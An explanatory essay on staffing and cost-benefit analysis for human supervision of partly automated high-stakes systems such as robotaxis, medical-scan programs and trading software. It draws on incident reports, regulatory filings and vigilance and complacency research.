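# Human supervision of partly automated high-stakes systems: how much is needed and whether automation still saves labour

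## What supervisors of automated systems do

A robotaxi from the Chinese company Pony.ai, with nobody in the driver's seat, comes to a temporary road closure where a traffic officer is waving vehicles away. The car requests help from an office, where an operator, Lan Zhi, looks at the scene on a screen and suggests another route. The car's software then plans the detour and drives it. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, presents this as routine work for Lan, who may also call one passenger about a seat belt and another about forgotten earphones during the day.

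A conventional taxi needs a driver for every hour it works. Lan's car needs a person only occasionally, and the hoped-for saving in labour comes from that difference. How many people like Lan does a fleet need so that someone is free whenever a car gets into difficulty? Counting all their work, does the service still use less labour than the one it replaced? The same questions arise when people supervise other machines that mostly run themselves, such as drones, trains, industrial plants, and programs that read medical scans or write code.

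Such systems are partly automated, meaning the machine does most of the task but the service can't run without some human involvement. Robotaxi companies usually call their cars fully autonomous, which is defensible in the industry's vocabulary. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard set of definitions for driving automation, puts a car at Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 if, within a set area and set conditions, it can do all the driving and bring itself to a stop when something fails. The level describes the car's abilities and doesn't specify how many people support it from an office.

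The systems that matter here are also high-stakes, meaning that an error can kill or injure someone, or cause a loss far larger than the cost of an hour's supervision. Supervising a system that drives a car or reads cancer scans can easily cost less than the errors it would otherwise make, whereas supervising a program that recommends songs would cost more than its errors do, even though they are frequent.

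### Four kinds of supervision

A safety monitor sits inside or beside the machine, watches it continuously and can take over at once. Sun Jian, a former driving instructor, did this job at Pony.ai from 2021. A monitor in the driver's seat sees the road directly and has the wheel and the brake, but may not have enough time to use them. With a Level 2 driver-assistance system, the car may give no warning before it does something wrong, so the person has only the time between noticing the mistake and the crash. At Level 3, the car prompts the person to take over and, under J3016, can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

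Sun told Wong that the car might need five or six takeovers in a day. If each lasted a minute, six would fill six minutes of an eight-hour shift, and Sun would spend the other seven hours and 54 minutes watching a car that was driving acceptably. Companies would like to stop paying for those hours, but nobody knows beforehand when a takeover will be needed.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the machine when it asks, and the machine keeps control throughout. The aim is to use the person's time only when the machine needs help. J3016 calls this help "event-driven" and distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the ability to notice and respond to an alert. Someone can hear a fire alarm, for example, without having been watching it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the American robotaxi company's assistants do not continuously monitor a car or a group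 of cars.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an assistant who receives a request can see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives, and can rewind to see what led up to the problem. The request may be a simple question, such as which lane a confusing row of traffic cones is meant to close. The assistant can answer it, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, suggest a path by drawing it. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may reject it.

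The time an assistant has to answer depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Seven American companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car stops first and then sends a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. Waymo reports that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the great majority of its requests before any person replies. An assistant therefore works under some pressure, but a late answer should delay the passenger without endangering them.

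In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and controls the speed. They watch through cameras over a wireless link, so both the video and their commands arrive slightly late. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, reviewed experiments in which steady delays below 170 or 300 milliseconds, depending on the study, had little effect on remote drivers, while longer delays could make them drive worse. Waymo, which does not use remote driving, reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its assistants abroad. If a remote driver had that delay in each direction, a car would travel 22 feet at 30 miles an hour, or about seven feet at 10 miles an hour, between a child stepping out and the brake taking hold, not counting the driver's reaction time.

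A remote driver can handle only one car at a time, so a fleet that relied on remote driving would save little labour. This helps explain why companies that allow remote driving keep it slow. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort that starts from a standstill and is limited to 10 miles an hour. It is meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to fetch it.

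The line between advising a car and driving it is less clear than the companies suggest. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, a critique by Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist in self-driving safety, lists decisions that assistants may face, such as whether a shape in the road is a person, whether a car may enter the oncoming lane, and whether it is safe to move after a collision. Koopman's test is whether the person's decision can hurt somebody, regardless of which controls the person has. The British standards body's definition of remote driving (BSI, 2023) also covers more than steering. It includes watching the road remotely in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. This definition is more useful for staffing, because a person who must be ready to intervene at any instant cannot also answer another car's question.

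The last kind of supervision happens after the machine has finished. A radiologist rechecks a scan that a program has analysed, or a lawyer reviews a brief that a program has drafted. The checker sees the finished output, and sometimes the material it was based on, and can accept, correct or reject it. Checkers usually have more time than people supervising cars on the road, since a wrong diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it. But their work grows with the amount of output. They still have to check every page when a program writes well, whereas people supervising cars get fewer requests for help as the cars drive better.

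### Flagged and silent errors

A flagged error is a difficulty that the system detects and reports, such as the closed road in Lan's case. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium, calls the conditions that lead a vehicle to request help "triggers". A silent error is a mistake that the system does not detect, so no trigger fires and only a person who is already watching or checking can catch it. Koopman described the danger to AutoVision News as a car that is "driving confused without realizing it" (*AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*).

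One crash in San Francisco involved both a problem the system flagged and one it did not. A robotaxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian, who ended up trapped underneath it. By Koopman's account, the car sent a crash alert to its operations centre, but its software had misdiagnosed what had happened. The car began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian along. A larger team in the operations centre would have made no difference, because the car did not wait for a response before moving.

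Supervisors can introduce silent errors. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a second case, in which federal investigators found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that safeguard failed in both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that advice carries risk.

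Flagged errors and silent errors need separate staffing calculations. Flagged errors arrive as requests, which a shared team can handle if it is large enough. Silent errors need continuous watching or checking, and the important measure is the catch rate, the share of these errors that a supervisor notices and corrects in time. A fall in requests could mean that the cars have become more capable or that they have become worse at detecting when they need help, and the request log alone is not enough to tell which.

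### Safe stops and field response

Remote assistance works only if the machine can wait for help. A safe stop is a state in which it can wait with little risk, such as being parked at the roadside. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's cars pulled over on their own. Yu Fei, another operator, then spent several hours going from car to car on a screen, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers. One person could do this for many cars because they had all stopped.

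J3016 calls this state a "minimal risk condition", a looser standard than the everyday idea of safety. It covers both a car on the shoulder and one stopped in its lane. The wording matters more now that a UN forum has adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal from two months earlier, pointed out that the text required no report when a car stopped successfully but in an unsafe place.

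An automated car that stops and waits can harm people even when the car itself is in no danger. Near the scene of a shooting in Austin, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), a police officer got in and drove it out of the way. Every minute the car waited harmed the people who needed the ambulance.

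Supervisors who wait for requests can also receive too many at once, so a team that copes easily on an ordinary day may sometimes be far too small. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but many of the cars asked for confirmation at about the same time. In a statement quoted by InsideEVs, Waymo acknowledged that this created a backlog of requests and that the delays added to the congestion.

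Field response means sending staff to a machine that remote help cannot free. Waymo says on a help page that a roadside team will reach stranded passengers within a few minutes and can drive them the rest of the way. The causes are often simple. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* mentions doors left open and batteries that run flat before the car reaches a charger. Every new city needs its own roadside crew because a crew can help only nearby cars, whereas a remote assistant in Arizona can help a car in any city.

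### From requests to a payroll

How busy a remote team is depends on the request rate, which is how often one machine requests human help per hour or per mile, and the handling time, which is how long each request occupies a supervisor. The load, or average number of supervisors busy at once, is the fleet's requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. If 300 cars each send one request every two hours and each request takes two minutes to handle, the load is 150 × 2/60, or five supervisors.

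Outsiders have to estimate these inputs. All seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help. Handling times also vary widely. Waymo describes them in seconds, but a Zoox manager told Axios that when police activity in Las Vegas trapped several of the Amazon-owned company's robotaxis, the problem took about ten minutes to clear, even with remote help (*Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, 2026). If an assistant stayed with it throughout, that incident took about as much time as sixty ten-second requests.

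The load is the number of people busy at a given moment, and a company has to work out how many employees it needs to cover that load. A post is one supervisor's seat that somebody must fill at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee typically works 40 of them, so each post takes 168/40 = 4.2 employees, plus cover for holidays and illness.

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three. This averages 42 hours a week and lowers the number of people needed per post from 4.2 to four. Goodall assumed the same average week when estimating the staff for a national fleet. If each person is away for seven weeks of the year through leave and sickness, an assumption for illustration, 4.2 becomes 4.9. Breaks can raise the number further. At the shuttle company May Mobility, a shift of seven hours and 45 minutes contains six hours and 55 minutes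 of active work. If someone else has to cover breaks of that length, 4.9 becomes about 5.4.

A supervision ratio, the number of machines in service for each supervisor on duty, means little without knowing which machines and people are counted. If ten supervisors are on duty for 300 cars in service, the ratio is 30 to 1. Keeping those ten posts filled day and night takes at least 42 employees, or one for about every seven cars. Waymo's published figures, roughly 70 assistants for a fleet of 3,000, count only the assistants on duty and leave out the roadside crews.

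## Working out how much supervision an error rate and its consequences justify

One post filled around the clock takes at least four employees, so a company needs a way to decide whether the post is worth having. The simplest way is to compare the losses a supervisor prevents with what the supervisor costs, measuring both per hour of one machine's work. Supervision pays for itself when

e × c × L > w / n

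- e is the error rate: how many serious errors one machine makes per hour.
- c is the catch rate.
- L is the average loss, in dollars, from an error that nobody corrects.
- w is the cost of keeping one supervisor on duty for an hour, including cover for breaks and leave.
- n is the number of machines that the supervisor watches.

If an unsupervised machine makes e errors an hour on average, and each error causes an average loss of L, the expected loss is e × L an hour. A supervisor who catches a share c of the errors prevents e × c × L of that loss. The supervisor costs w an hour and oversees n machines, so each machine's share of the cost is w / n.

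Suppose a machine makes one serious error in every 10,000 hours and each error costs $500,000. Without supervision, errors cost an average of $50 an hour. A supervisor who catches half of them saves $25 per machine-hour. If the supervisor costs $40 an hour, breaking even requires watching 40/25, or 1.6, machines, so watching one loses money and watching two makes a small gain.

If engineers cut the error rate a hundredfold, the same supervisor saves only 25 cents per machine-hour and has to watch at least 160 machines to be worth $40 an hour. So the more reliable the machines are, the more of them each supervisor must watch to justify the expense. More severe errors reduce that minimum in the same proportion. If the safer machine's rare errors cost $50 million each, the minimum goes back to 1.6 machines.

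Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break expected loss down into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the size of the harm. Supervision reduces the second. In their example, which uses invented figures, a lender's program decides 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. Human review cuts the share of failures that cause harm from 85%, with little oversight, to 15%. Review therefore prevents harm from 21 failures a month, saving $1.05 million, for an assumed $100,000 in staff time and delay. It would cost more than it saves if the program failed on fewer than about 0.3% of applications.

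The test must also account for needless interventions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models a checker's chance of detecting an error, holds the false-alarm rate fixed because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose supervisors of the safer machine needlessly stop each one once in 100 hours, at a cost of $10 per stop. This reduces the hourly benefit per machine from 25 cents to 15 and raises the minimum from 160 machines to 267.

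### One person watching many machines

The minimum of 160 assumes that someone watching 160 machines catches as large a share of the errors as someone watching one, which is unlikely. If each error leaves only a few seconds to act, and a person can look at only one machine at a time, a supervisor of n machines has a 1/n chance of looking at the right one. There are n times as many errors, but the supervisor catches only 1/n of the previous share, so they catch the same number as they would watching one machine. The supervisor in the first example therefore saves $25 an hour however many machines they watch, which is less than the $40 an hour they cost.

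Real catch rates may fall less steeply than that, and experiments are needed to measure how steeply. The table gives the minimum number of machines per supervisor under three assumptions, with the same $500,000 loss and $40 wage cost as before.

| Catch rate when one person watches n machines | Minimum n at one error per 10,000 hours | Minimum n at one error per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1.6 | 160 |
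| 1/2 divided by the square root of n | 2.6 | 25,600 |
| 1/2 divided by n | Never pays | Never pays |

A supervisor watching 25,600 machines, which is an unrealistic staffing plan, would catch about 0.3% of the errors. The job would pay for itself on paper, but nearly every error would go uncorrected. With two machines per supervisor, the catch rate would be respectable, but the company would spend $20 per machine-hour to save less than 25 cents. Continuous watching of a fairly reliable machine can therefore be too expensive when each supervisor has few machines and useless when each has many, with no good ratio in between.

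One way to reduce the number of supervisors is to have them watch only at dangerous moments. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) simulated a day of freeway traffic in three Californian counties, using sensor counts from a Wednesday in August 2018. A remote supervisor oversaw an automated car only when it was about to merge and both it and another vehicle could reach the merge point within five seconds. With a quarter of the traffic automated, Los Angeles County needed at most 32 supervisors at once, compared with 5,067 if every automated car had its own.

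That is a reduction of more than 99%, and each supervisor still gives one car their full attention. The reduction is possible because a merge is easy to predict from a map and the positions of nearby vehicles. The simulation assumes that the cars drive acceptably everywhere else, and it leaves out breaks and the time a person needs between tasks. It also does not cover errors that occur without warning on an ordinary stretch of road.

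### Splitting the error rate

The error rate in the test combines flagged and silent errors, which need separate terms:

benefit per machine-hour = (e × c × L for flagged errors) + (e × c × L for silent errors)

For a remote team that only answers requests, the catch rate in the second term is zero. In the earlier fleet, each car requests help every two hours and each request occupies someone for two minutes. If an unanswered request costs $20 in delay and lost fares, answering them all is worth $10 per machine-hour, while the handling time costs about 67 cents. The company has good reason to employ the assistants, even after paying for the time they spend waiting. But if the same cars make one silent error in 10,000 hours, at $500,000 each, those errors cost the company another $50 per machine-hour, which a team of any size can't prevent.

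Waymo's errors at roadworks in 2026 were largely silent. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, six Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On one day in May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

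Engineers can turn some silent errors into flagged ones by making the machine more cautious. Waymo's remedy made its cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. Every affected car had the new software by the end of June, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Waymo's next remedy was to stop driving on freeways.

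More caution also means more requests, so somebody has to decide how doubtful a case must be before a person sees it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a cost formula for programs that carry out office work in steps. Handing a step to a person is worthwhile when the chance of the program getting it wrong, times the penalty for an error, exceeds the extra cost of having the person decide. If the person adds $10 and an error costs $5,000, the program should hand over any step with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but counts the cost of errors that reviewers miss as part of the cost of review.

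Both rules need a system that can estimate its own chance of error, and systems with similar accuracy may differ in this ability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system was probably better at identifying its own mistakes. A buyer who looked only at their error rates would have budgeted for the same number of reviewers for both.

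Flagging an error doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects it. In the school bus case mentioned earlier, in Austin in January 2026, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No", according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Better training or a second opinion might have prevented that. A month earlier, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) had described a software defect with the same result, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus set off before its lights and stop arm were off.

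### Time to harm and safe stops

A person who notices an error still needs time to correct it. In January 2026 a nine-year-old in Santa Monica ran into the road from between two queuing cars, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The investigators have not determined the cause, and the car may have made no error, but no remote assistant could have helped before the impact. Hickert and colleagues cite Cruise's figure that its remote staff answered 98% of sessions within three seconds. At 17 miles an hour a car covers 75 feet in that time, and the assistant still has to understand the scene.

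When harm arrives this fast, a remote team's catch rate is close to zero at any ratio. Only the car's own braking, or perhaps a safety monitor with a foot near the pedal, can help. If the car has already stopped safely, the team has minutes rather than seconds, so a three-second response is fast enough. Goodall similarly argues that remote assistance can tolerate wireless delays because the car should ask for help from a safe place, ideally while stationary.

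This works only if the machine comes to a complete stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, involving cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross and slowed down, but might not stop. A car could still reach the water before anyone had time to advise it.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, point out that air traffic supervisors work with distances of tens of kilometres, which gives them longer to respond than supervisors of cars have. At cruising height a crew may have several minutes to work through a fault, but close to the ground it has only seconds. An aircraft also has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so a supervisor who took over a failing one could not park it and turn to another. Unless the automation can land by itself after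 a failure, somebody able to fly the aircraft has to be available for the whole flight.

With medical scans, the danger comes from silent errors, such as a missed tumour. Most scans can wait for a second look, though a suspected stroke can't. The checker can also review scans one at a time, so the test applies to each scan separately. Suppose the program misses one important finding in every 1,000 scans, a miss costs $50,000, and rechecking finds half of the misses. Each recheck then saves $25 on average. Five minutes of a radiologist's time at $200 an hour costs about $17, so rechecking every scan saves money as long as the program misses an important finding in more than about one in 1,500 scans.

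The size of the loss also depends on how long a fault runs. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. If the losses built up evenly, stopping it after five minutes would have held them to about $49 million. An automatic limit on trading losses could have done that without anyone watching, and unlike human supervision, it would cost little more as the number of trades grew. Before hiring supervisors, a company should compare them with spending the same money on a better machine or a better way to stop it.

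### Objections to the expected-loss test

Governments that put a price on preventing a death, which many people object to, usually start from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation has used a figure close to that in recent years. Suppose an automated fleet averages 20 miles an hour and makes one fatal error per 100 million miles, a little better than the death rate for American traffic as a whole. It would then cause one death every five million hours, which at $13 million per death is $2.60 per machine-hour. A supervisor who costs $40 an hour and could prevent half of these deaths would save $1.30 per machine-hour, and so would have to watch at least 31 cars at once to justify the expense.

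Critics reply that willingness to pay depends on income, and that the person who dies never agreed to the price. Both points are right, but someone still has to decide how much supervision to pay for, even if they refuse to name a price. Rearranging the test gives the cost of preventing one death as w / (n × e × c). If the same supervisor watched ten of these cars and still caught half of the fatal errors, each death prevented would cost $40 million. A company that decides against hiring the supervisor has decided that this is too much, even if nobody calculated the figure. Publishing the cost per death prevented would at least let regulators and the public dispute the decision.

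The test is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose a fleet could suffer a $5 billion disaster, perhaps from a faulty update that makes many cars malfunction at once. If that happens once in 100 million machine-hours, it adds $50 per machine-hour to the expected loss, as much as all the serious errors in the first example. If the rate is a tenth of that, it adds $5. A fleet of 3,000 cars running day and night takes almost four years to accumulate 100 million hours, so its operator can't use the fleet's own record to tell the two rates apart in time to be useful.

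Knowing about one disaster doesn't help much either, because the size of a loss doesn't show how often failures happen. Srivastava and Sah calculate from Knight Capital's $440 million loss that the firm's software release had a 98% chance of failing. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and an assumed 90% chance that a failure would do harm. To estimate how often releases fail, they would need to know how many went smoothly.

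An average also doesn't show whether errors happen at the same time. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on the same day in May ran the same software, so whatever caused one error could cause another. Somebody watching all seven might have had to correct several errors at once, and might have caught a smaller share of them than the average suggests. A firm may also fail before its losses average out. Knight nearly exhausted its capital in those 45 minutes, and another company bought it. A cautious operator would use the highest error rate consistent with its evidence and limit how many machines one fault can affect.

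The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If a company pays only a fifth of the cost of each error and the people it injures bear the rest, L in its calculation falls from $500,000 to $100,000, and the minimum number of machines per supervisor that makes supervision worthwhile rises from 1.6 to eight. With four machines per supervisor and an unchanged catch rate, supervision would be worth its cost to society but not to the company. Making the company liable for the full loss would remove this difference, at least for harms that courts can trace and money can compensate.

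Liability doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose the risk at all. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Even if total harm falls that far, road workers may face a new danger and get no benefit in return. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, calling its cars' repeated incursions into active construction zones an "imminent hazard". The incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, as Waymo emphasised to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Expected losses could still justify the ban, since a car driving at speed among workers could easily kill one, but the department did not wait for a record of losses from which to calculate them.

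Some duties don't depend on the expected loss. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children. In Austin, six vehicles passed such a bus, five of them apparently with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. The average harm from passing a stopped bus may well be small, and a company might calculate that preventing it was not worth a supervisor's wages, but few parents would accept that as a reason. The law doesn't let drivers pass the bus if they pay for the expected damage, and it would be odd to let a company do so because it can estimate the damage better.

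### Risk ceilings and reasonable practicability

One reply to these objections is to keep the cost test but add a fixed limit on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of roughly one in 1,000 for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public, as the limit of what is tolerable. Lonkar suggests a similar arrangement for financial documents, with separate limits for critical mistakes such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign. A program that exceeds one of these limits fails, however well it reads everything else. The limits apply to the upper end of the uncertainty range for the error rate, so a short run without mistakes is not enough to pass.

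A ceiling on errors can rule out a staffing plan that the cost test would accept. Suppose a regulator allows at most one uncorrected serious error in 100,000 hours, and the machine makes one in 10,000. Supervisors would have to catch at least 90% of the errors. If they catch only half, the service exceeds the ceiling, even if every supervisor saves more money than they cost. If adding supervisors wouldn't raise that share enough, the operator has to improve the machine or restrict where it works, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways.

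Below the ceiling, British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the test, this means multiplying the benefit by a factor greater than one, which the law doesn't fix. With a factor of three, for example, the $25 benefit counts as $75, so a supervisor for every machine becomes mandatory at $40 an hour, although it would fail the plain test. For the machine that is a hundred times safer, the benefit counts as 75 cents, and the minimum number of machines per supervisor falls from 160 to 54.

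Both rules still require judgement, because somebody has to choose the ceiling and the factor. A ceiling can also increase total harm if it removes a machine that is safer than whatever replaces it. Many passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on a Californian freeway will go with a human driver instead. If Waymo's overall crash figures held on freeways, the ban would make road workers safer and other road users less safe. The closed-lane incidents are a reason to doubt that the overall figures apply there, and testing this would require many more miles of freeway driving.

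## Estimating how many errors a supervisor will catch

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a supervisor catches half of a machine's serious errors. The result depends on that figure as much as on the error rate. To catch an error, a supervisor has to be looking at the right moment, recognise what is wrong and respond correctly before the harm happens, so the catch rate is a product:

c = a × d × r

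- a is the chance that the supervisor is attending to the right machine when the error happens.
- d is the chance that an attentive supervisor recognises the error.
- r is the chance that a supervisor who has recognised it responds correctly and in time.

If each of the three chances is 80%, the supervisor catches 51% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect attention would raise that only to 64%, because the other two chances would still be 80%.

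### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his test, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring for infrequent signals, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In experiments with many other tasks, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

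Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of attempts to explain this decline. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become less willing to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. A company can make supervisors more willing to report by telling them to intervene when in doubt, though this will cause more needless stops. That instruction won't help someone who is daydreaming, and Mackworth found that urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect.

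A 10% fall would only lower a catch rate of 50% to 45%. But Mackworth's volunteers had far more to notice than most people who supervise automation. In three classic experiments that Klein and Feltmate compare, about 30 signals appeared every hour. If a car makes a serious error once in 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 1,800 hours a year will wait more than five years for one on average.

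### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Experts doing their normal work show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

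Part of the difference comes from people's willingness to report an error. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and volunteers had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. As the share of rows with a larger disk rose from 2% to 36%, volunteers found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

These results undermine the expected-loss test's assumption that engineers can reduce the error rate without changing the catch rate. When a machine makes fewer errors, its supervisor will probably miss a larger share of them. It is hard to say how much larger, because no laboratory can keep volunteers waiting years for an error. Some driving errors are also more conspicuous than a faint tumour. People detect signals more reliably when they are stronger and last longer (up to about four seconds), so a supervisor is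 more likely to notice a car drifting steadily towards a kerb than one that has briefly misread a sign.

### Reliance on a system that is usually right

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for inadequate monitoring of a machine that seldom fails. If a car makes a serious error once in 10,000 hours, a five-second glance away has roughly a one-in-seven-million chance of coinciding with the start of one. An operator can therefore look away thousands of times without seeing any harm, and this can become a habit.

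Uber's self-driving division used to put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In the autumn of 2017 the company gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Even with one person per car, its site in Tempe, Arizona, employed 254 operators for 40 cars, so a second person in each car was expensive.

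About five months after the change, on the night of March 18, 2018, one of the Tempe cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her previous path each time. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

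The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

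The operator broke a clear rule, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for failing to guard against complacency. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. The operator who crashed had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received an award for her performance. The investigators thought a second person would have kept watch too and reminded the driver to do the job.

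An automatic safeguard might also have prevented the death. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Complacency also affects people who check finished work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people using an imperfect automated aid overlook problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts make the same mistakes, and training and instructions did not prevent them.

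Checkers may also have too little time to form their own judgement. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the system tended to mark badly. The workshops didn't measure how many errors anyone caught, so they can't show whether the selective approach works better.

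### Loss of skill and awareness

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the routine work through which operators learn to handle a process, but still expects them to take over when it fails. Operators also take over without having followed the events that led to the problem. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

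Airline pilots who rely heavily on automation mostly keep their ability to fly by hand, but they become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, according to earlier research reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). A remote assistant who never steers the vehicle depends almost entirely on those last three skills.

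The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced a program that points out possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without the program in the three months after. The estimated fall was six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

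The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may have remained. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

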